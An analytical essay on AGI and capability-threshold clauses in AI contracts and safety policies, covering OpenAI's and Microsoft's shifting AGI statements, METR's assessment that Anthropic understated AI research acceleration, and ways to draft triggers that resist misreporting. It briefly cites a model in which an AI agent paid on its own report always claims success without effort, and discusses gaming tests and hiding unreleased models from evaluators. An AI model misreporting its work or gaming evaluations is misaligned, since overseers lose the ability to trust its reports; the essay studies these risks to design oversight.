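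The contract gave OpenAI a reason to make AGI sound close and Microsoft a reason to make it sound distant. But Altman and Nadella may have believed what they said, and both had other reasons to say it. Altman was raising large sums for computing power, and investors would pay more if they thought AGI was near. Nadella was selling AI products to businesses, which care more about savings than about a theoretical milestone.

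Altman wasn't consistent, either. In August 2025, when the clause still gave OpenAI's board great power, he said AGI was not a very useful term. A month later he told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be very surprised if there were no "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do" by 2030, according to Fortune (2025). He also said OpenAI's newest model was already smarter than he was. A chief executive trying to build a case for declaring AGI would be unlikely to tell the public that the term wasn't very useful.

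### Brockman's "AGI era"

By September 2026, OpenAI could no longer escape its payments to Microsoft by declaring AGI. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Brockman told reporters at a briefing that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era."

A reporter asked Brockman whether this was a formal declaration. He answered that the term AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to The New Stack, quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). He had also described AGI as a "gray, fuzzy thing".

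OpenAI does not appear to have formally declared that it has reached AGI. Greg Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached it, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). The Washington Post quoted him as saying "I think we're there", according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026). The opening of OpenAI's launch post calls Astra the world's most intelligent model and lists its test results, but does not announce that AGI has arrived.

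Brockman had been vaguer still in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. When the interviewer remarked that AGI was finally out of the Microsoft agreement, Brockman didn't respond to the point. He said people had their own definitions of AGI, and that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise. Later he said "we're into the AGI era now", but added that the model that crosses most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next one.

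A contract would have required a choice between those three models, because under the October 2025 terms that choice could have moved the end of OpenAI's revenue-share payments by months. Brockman could leave it open because no payment to Microsoft depended on it.

Taken literally, his statement to the reporter that no contract depends on AGI would also mean that AGI isn't the undisclosed milestone that obliges Amazon to buy $35 billion of shares. This inference is weak because The New Stack paraphrased him and took him to be talking about Microsoft.

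### Why OpenAI's language may have changed

The payoff model doesn't clearly predict that removing the clause would lead OpenAI to speak more freely, as it did. A release trigger rewards a successful formal declaration, so removing it should make OpenAI less eager to claim AGI. But a casual claim earned OpenAI nothing under the contract and could have started a fight with Microsoft, so removing the clause made casual claims less risky. Because the model can explain either more claims or fewer, what happened gives it little support.

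The record is mixed on whether OpenAI's executives became bolder soon after the April 2026 amendment. They should have, whatever model they had to show, if fear of the contract had been their main restraint. 龙 reports in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* that Altman said in a July podcast that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6, then the company's newest model, was near the threshold. That was a strong claim, but weaker than his remark in late 2025 that "we built AGI". He made that remark while the clause was in force, so the contract evidently didn't stop him from claiming AGI informally.

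The change could have come in September instead of April because Astra was a better model. If so, OpenAI would have made similar claims about Astra even with the clause in place, and independent tests would show a large improvement, as some did. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle test, using the standard software, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored over 60%. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, against 78.5% for Sol. But the two models scored the same on Artificial Analysis' broader index, so the improvement depended on what the test measured.

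If the claims were marketing, they should appear at product launches, avoid any exact test of AGI, and be easy to repeat for the next model. Brockman's remarks fit this description well. Gizmodo notes that AI companies commonly exaggerate when they release a model, and Siegler argues that OpenAI had nothing to lose by using AGI as a marketing term once the term had no agreed meaning. Altman apparently held a similar view. *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), a post on an automated blog, quotes him telling a podcast a few days earlier that AGI was "like an irrelevant marketing term". If the quotation is accurate, OpenAI's two most senior leaders were not working from an agreed message about AGI.

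A planned share offering gives executives a reason to sound optimistic, but also to choose words that would be hard to prove false. "I think we're there" is an opinion, and securities law is more lenient toward sincere opinions than toward statements of fact. If legal caution explains Brockman's wording at the briefing, OpenAI's prospectus should be more cautious than he was. Investors can check this if the company files a prospectus publicly, and a plain statement there that OpenAI has built AGI would count against the explanation.

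These explanations can all be true at once, and they overlap when a company preparing to sell shares launches a powerful model. The definitions of AGI also shifted. Constantin says OpenAI defines AGI as systems generally smarter than humans, whereas Franzen, reporting on the same launch, used the charter's wording about economically valuable work. A reader comparing Brockman's claim with an earlier one may be comparing two different milestones.

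The comparison covers only one company and one amendment, so it is weak evidence about the clause's effect. A better test would follow several AI companies through the same months, some with an AGI clause and some without. If only the company that had lost its clause became bolder, the contract would be a more likely cause.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Thresholds also appear in voluntary safety policies, where developers commit to precautions they will take when their models reach a stated level of capability. These thresholds work like burden triggers, except that usually no counterparty can sue. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which applies if the company observes or expects a sufficient speed-up.

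METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined internal data from Anthropic in October 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, November 2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. In a separate review that month, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

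A company that would face a burden for crossing a threshold has a reason to understate its progress, but an understatement doesn't show that the company meant to mislead. When progress is accelerating, even a careful report will understate a company's current pace if its data are a few months old at publication. Researchers also disagree about how to measure the help they get from AI. Anthropic gave METR the access it needed to criticise the report, and a company determined to hide its progress would have had reason to refuse that access.

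On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The timing doesn't show that METR's findings prompted the announcement, since the share offering could also have prompted it.

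Because the policy covered expected progress, Anthropic could report the threshold before its current models had crossed it. Under a narrower policy, it could have waited for proof. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than test results, and a company that wanted to avoid the threshold's requirements could forecast slower progress. METR could compare Anthropic's claims with internal records, but most readers could not. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

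## How to draft a trigger that is harder to misreport

The surest way to stop a developer from misreporting a milestone is to make nothing in the contract depend on it. Microsoft and OpenAI mostly did this in April 2026, when they replaced most or all of the AGI clause with fixed dates and a cap on OpenAI's payments. Parties considering the same change should first consider what the clause was meant to do.

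### Whether to have a trigger

With fixed dates, neither company gains by declaring or denying AGI, and each can plan years ahead. But OpenAI wanted AGI kept out of the licence in 2019, and fixed dates don't do that. OpenAI had already lost much of that protection by October 2025, when Microsoft gained the right to use post-AGI models through 2032. Suppose OpenAI releases a system in 2029 that can do most of the world's work. Under the April terms, Microsoft can sell products based on it for about three more years, and OpenAI keeps paying its revenue share through 2030 unless the payments reach the cap first.

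A fixed date can't exactly replace a trigger, because nobody knows when the milestone will arrive. A trigger can also make a deal possible when the parties disagree about the timing. Suppose a licence to a human-level model would be worth $50 billion. The developer thinks there is an 80% chance of building one during the contract, and the counterparty thinks the chance is 10%. The developer would want at least $40 billion to include such a model, and the counterparty would pay at most $5 billion. They can still agree on a price for everything else if the licence ends when the developer builds a human-level model.

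The argument for dropping the trigger is that a licence that could end at any time is a poor basis for a business, and that a developer can exploit the uncertainty. Siegler writes that the clause gave OpenAI power over Microsoft, and that OpenAI gave it up to sell its models through Amazon's cloud. If so, the limit was weak protection for the public it was meant to benefit, because the company that promised it could trade it for a commercial advantage.

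Drafters who mainly want to share the gains from AI can tie payments to profits the developer has earned. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studied a promise by developers to donate a large part of any extremely large profits. In its model, developers benefited from joining under a wide range of conditions, and rarely wanted to withdraw even after learning how capable their rivals were. Accountants can check earned profits more easily than the earning potential in the 2023 Microsoft contract, although a developer could still move profits to a sister company.

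A capability trigger is hard to justify if the parties only want to divide money. It makes more sense if they want to limit who controls a powerful system, or to require safety measures before anyone uses it, because a trigger based on profits may take effect too late for either purpose.

### Ten steps in place of one jump

If the parties keep a trigger, they can reduce the gain from a small overstatement by releasing the obligation in steps. Suppose a score of 75 on a test releases the developer from a $20 billion obligation. A developer whose model scores 74 can gain the full $20 billion by overstating its score by one point. If the contract instead releases $2 billion at each of ten scores between 50 and 95, reporting a score one step higher gains $2 billion. The developer could still claim the full $20 billion, but it would have to defend a score of 95 for a model that scores 74.

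The penalties have to change too. In the earlier example, a rejected declaration cost the developer $5 billion and the dispute cost $1 billion. At those costs, a $2 billion step would be worth declaring only with at least an 86% chance of success, and many honest developers would not report it. If both costs fell to a tenth, the break-even chance would return to 24%. A false declaration with a 30% chance would then still gain $150 million on average, down from $1.5 billion. With a $1 billion penalty and a $100 million dispute, the break-even chance is about 37%, so a true declaration with a 50% chance of success is profitable but a false one with a 30% chance is not.

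Steps also reduce the temptation to report a figure just below a limit. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, which METR calculated from figures in the private version of the report. With a single limit at 2, a company at 1.97 has the same duties as a company at 1.2. With steps at 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 2, the company at 1.97 would already have taken on three quarters of the duties.

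However, ten steps can cause ten disputes. At $100 million each, they would cost as much as the single large dispute they replaced. A smooth scale is worse in this respect. If $20 billion were spread evenly over 50 points, each point would be worth $400 million, and the parties could argue over ordinary variation between test runs. Some rights also can't be divided easily. A counterparty can lose its exclusive licence one product at a time, but once it has learned a secret research method, that knowledge can't be taken back in stages.

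### Several measures and fixed settings

A developer can train for any single test that determines its payment. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) gives the example of a contract that relies heavily on the length of a model's answers, which leads the provider to tune the model to write longer ones.

A single measure may also miss the ability that matters. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Loss helps forecast a model's strength, but it does not depend on the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. If a developer's obligations began at a stated loss, it could stop pretraining just short of that point and put more work into the second stage.

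Requiring a model to pass most of several different tests can make it less likely that an unqualified model passes or a qualified one fails. AGI Society describes a proposal by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage for ten very different tasks, in which success at eight or more would be strong evidence of general ability. Suppose an unqualified model has a 30% chance of passing any one test through special preparation, and a qualified model has a 90% chance of passing it honestly. If the tests are independent and the contract requires two passes out of three, the unqualified model's chance falls to about 22% and the qualified model's rises to about 97%. Requiring all three passes would lower the chances to about 3% for the unqualified model and 73% for the qualified one.

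The stricter rule suits a trigger that pays the developer or releases it from an obligation. It would be a mistake for a trigger that burdens the developer, because the developer could avoid the burden by failing one test on purpose. Similar tests also give less protection than these figures suggest, since a trick that works on one may work on all of them.

The contract also has to specify how the test is run. With ARC Prize's standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3 at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter that preserved its reasoning, it scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the threshold were 50%, a developer using the standard set-up could choose whether the model passed by changing the effort setting.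 Drafters can prevent this by listing the permitted settings and counting the highest score among them. Because the list will need updating, the contract should name someone other than the developer to do this.

Drafters must also choose between testing one model and testing a company's models together. AGI Society notes that an internal OpenAI model produced the company's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra then formalised and checked it. A developer might reach a milestone only if the two count as one system.

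### Scheduled tests and a right to request one

The contract should change when someone determines that the milestone has been reached, and a declaration alone should have no effect. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) shows why with a model of an AI agent that earns a bonus for success. If the bonus depends on the agent's own report, the agent always reports success and makes no effort. Requiring a determination causes delay, and whoever makes it becomes a target for lobbying.

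If the contract lets either party request a determination, the developer can't avoid one by saying nothing. Outsiders sometimes disagree with a developer's own finding. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but says the company had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

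A counterparty could misuse its right to request determinations by making repeated requests, either to learn the developer's secrets or to pressure it during a renegotiation. Allowing only one request a year, and requiring the requesting party to pay if it loses, would limit this.

Scheduled tests make most requests unnecessary and keep the developer from staying ignorant of its own progress. They are cheap compared with the sums at stake, since none of ARC Prize's runs of Astra cost more than about $50,000. But a developer can finish a model the week after a test. With two tests a year, that can delay a $20 billion payment by almost six months, which is worth about $500 million at 5% interest. The contract can charge that interest from the day the model first reached the threshold, but the parties may then disagree about which day that was.

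### Access to unreleased models

A test of released products can't detect a hidden model. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that, until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo is concerned about safety, because some of the most serious risks may arise while a developer uses a model internally. A counterparty has the same problem if its rights depend on an unreleased model. Drafters should secure access to unreleased models before they increase penalties, because *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* proved that no finite penalty deters a profitable lie that nobody can detect.

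OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors show what a developer may accept. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab Transluce sets out the terms for a six-week study it will start in December 2026. Its staff will be able to examine at least one internal-only model and read models' raw reasoning. OpenAI must approve the staff, decides whether they get further access, and may request redactions. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models.

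OpenAI's control over further access would do more harm in a commercial contract than the publication ban, which would do little because the counterparty needs only the result. A developer hiding a model would refuse access to it. A contract should therefore give the tester a list of every model above a stated size, let the tester choose which to examine, and send disputes about access to someone outside the company. It should also require an officer of the developer to certify that the list is complete, so that the counterparty can sue over a specific false statement if a model is missing.

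The developer's confidential information still needs protection, especially when the counterparty builds competing models, as Microsoft does. A neutral tester can report only a pass or a fail. That prevents leaks but makes a mistaken result hard to challenge, so the arbitrator should be able to see the full report. When Anthropic redacted evidence from the October 2026 assessment, METR had the right to say so. Readers knew what kind of evidence was missing but could not evaluate it.

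Apollo's agreement with OpenAI sets a useful limit on redactions. OpenAI may request them for confidential information "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols. A commercial contract could bar testers from working for either party for a year afterwards, though this would shrink an already small group of qualified people.

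### Proof, interim rights and a final date

The contract should state who carries the burden of proof. If it followed the reasoning in the footnote to the Akorn decision, the developer would have to prove that it had reached a milestone that benefits it. Once the counterparty had produced credible evidence that the developer had reached a milestone that burdens it, such as a leaked test result, the developer would have to disprove it. This makes it harder for the developer to deny reaching a milestone, but lets a counterparty with a weak case force an expensive defence. The contract should therefore define "credible evidence", for example as a passing score on any one of the named tests.

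The parties also need rules for the months before a dispute over the trigger is decided. If a developer owes $500 million a month and can stop paying when it declares AGI, it keeps $4.5 billion during a nine-month dispute, even if it then loses. The contract can remove this reward by requiring the developer to pay the money into escrow, an account held by a neutral third party. A licence can't go into escrow, so the counterparty should be able to keep using the models during the dispute and pay a fair price for that use if it loses. Whichever party prefers the existing terms will then want to prolong the dispute, and a deadline for the decision limits how long it can do so.

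A final date prevents the developer from threatening to declare at every renegotiation for decades. Its effect on misreporting depends on the kind of trigger. If the licence would end in 2035 anyway, a false declaration in 2034 gains the developer only one year of freedom, so the temptation shrinks as the date approaches. If a payment expires in 2035, the temptation grows, because a developer that declares a few weeks late gets nothing. Drafters can reduce this pressure by phasing the payment out. If a $500 million payment falls by $50 million in each of the ten months after the deadline, missing it by a week costs the developer $50 million.

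### Wording choices from the court decisions

J&J owed nothing for its first milestone because the contract named one regulatory route and no alternative. Weinstein and colleagues suggest requiring any alternative approval that gives a similar result and is not significantly more burdensome. An AI contract can provide for "a successor test that the tester certifies as equally hard". The parties may disagree about what is equally hard, so they should also keep a secure copy of the original test as a fallback.

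An efforts clause needs a measurable comparison. In the example of the acquired lab, the buyer could promise the lab at least a tenth as much computing power each month as it gives its main model. Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2026) notes that J&J promised efforts to achieve the milestones, not just to develop the robots. If the buyer promises only to "support the lab's research", it can spend generously and still neglect the milestone. Even with a fixed share of computing power, the buyer can supply that share and transfer the best researchers elsewhere.

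A ban on avoiding the milestone should cover mixed motives. Krafton's promise applied only if avoidance was its "primary business purpose", so it could argue that it had a more important reason. Adding the words "even partly to avoid the milestone" removes that defence. J&J's promise to ignore the cost of the earnout went further. Weinstein and colleagues report that the trial court found the contract's wording more restrictive than the usual promise not to act for the purpose of thwarting an earnout.

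Motive remains hard to prove, so the contract should also forbid specific acts. Arnold & Porter's *Efforts and Earnouts* (2026) lists the acts that together broke J&J's promise. The equivalents for an AI lab might be moving its researchers, cancelling their milestone bonuses or postponing a scheduled test. A long list of banned acts can prevent sensible reorganisations. It would help to make an exception when the developer has a safety reason and records it in writing before acting. The record would also make it harder to invent a reason later.

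If the parties want specialists to decide what "human-level" means as well as measure it, they should appoint the specialists as arbitrators and expressly allow them to interpret the clause, even though the arbitrators' decisions can be appealed only on limited grounds. Weinstein and colleagues also suggest putting worked examples in the contract. One example could state whether a model that beats accountants but can't use a telephone counts as human-level.

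Finally, the contract needs a remedy for obstruction. Damages based on the chance of success can make a breach cheaper than the milestone payment, as the example of the lab's founders showed. The contract can instead treat the milestone as reached if the developer obstructs a finding that it was, and add any lost days to the deadline. Because this consequence is severe, it should apply only after a written warning and a short period to correct the problem. Otherwise, a counterparty could use it to punish a minor lapse such as a late email.

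### The licence clause, rewritten

The licence described at the start could end under a clause like this:

> The Licence ends when the Developer's board declares that a Model has reached human-level ability.

The revised version below is about 120 words long. Its schedules would define a Model and specify the Tester, the tests, the passing scores, the permitted settings and five groups of products.

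> The Tester shall run the five Schedule A tests on every Model, released or not, each April and October, and once a year at either party's request. It may replace a test with a successor it certifies as equally hard, and shall use whichever Schedule A settings score highest. Models that share weights count as one Model. When one Model passes *n* tests, the Licence ends for the first *n* product groups in Schedule B. Whoever asserts a pass must prove it. The Tester is an arbitrator and may interpret this clause. The Licence continues until the Tester rules. The Developer shall not withhold, weaken, divide or time a Model even partly to affect a result. If it does, the Tester may enter the result that the Developer avoided. The Licence ends in any case on December 31, 2035.

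Under the vague version, an early declaration ends the licence at once, and the counterparty has to sue to get it back. Under the revised version, a declaration has no effect, so to end the licence early the developer would have to pass tests that its model could not pass honestly. If escaping the whole licence were worth $20 billion and the five groups were equal in value, the developer would gain $4 billion from each wrongly passed test. The clause does not forbid training a model on the test questions, so the Tester would have to keep them secret.

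Under the vague version, the board can wait as long as it likes for a date that suits it. The revised clause limits the delay to about six months between scheduled tests, or less if the counterparty makes its yearly request. A developer that holds back a model until November breaks the clause only if it did so at least partly to affect the result, and the counterparty would need internal messages to prove that motive.

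Denying a capability also becomes harder, because the Tester examines every model whatever the board believes. But the counterparty usually wants its licence to continue. If the developer also prefers the existing terms, the two could agree to cancel the tests, and their contract can't stop them. If the limit is meant to protect the public, as OpenAI's was, the contract should let an independent body, such as a nonprofit with no stake in the licence, request a test and enforce the result.

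The revised clause works best against the simplest kind of redesign, in which the developer puts filters on one large model and sells it as separate coding, research and office products. The three products share weights, so they count as one. Three separately trained models would not count as one, and the counterparty would again have to prove a motive. The developer could also stop training before any model passes a test. The clause doesn't require it to continue, and a counterparty that wants to keep its licence has no reason to ask for that requirement.

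The clause is too elaborate for a small contract. A Tester's fee of $3 million a year would be trivial for a licence worth $20 billion but unreasonable for one worth $10 million. The parties to the smaller contract would do better to choose an end date instead.
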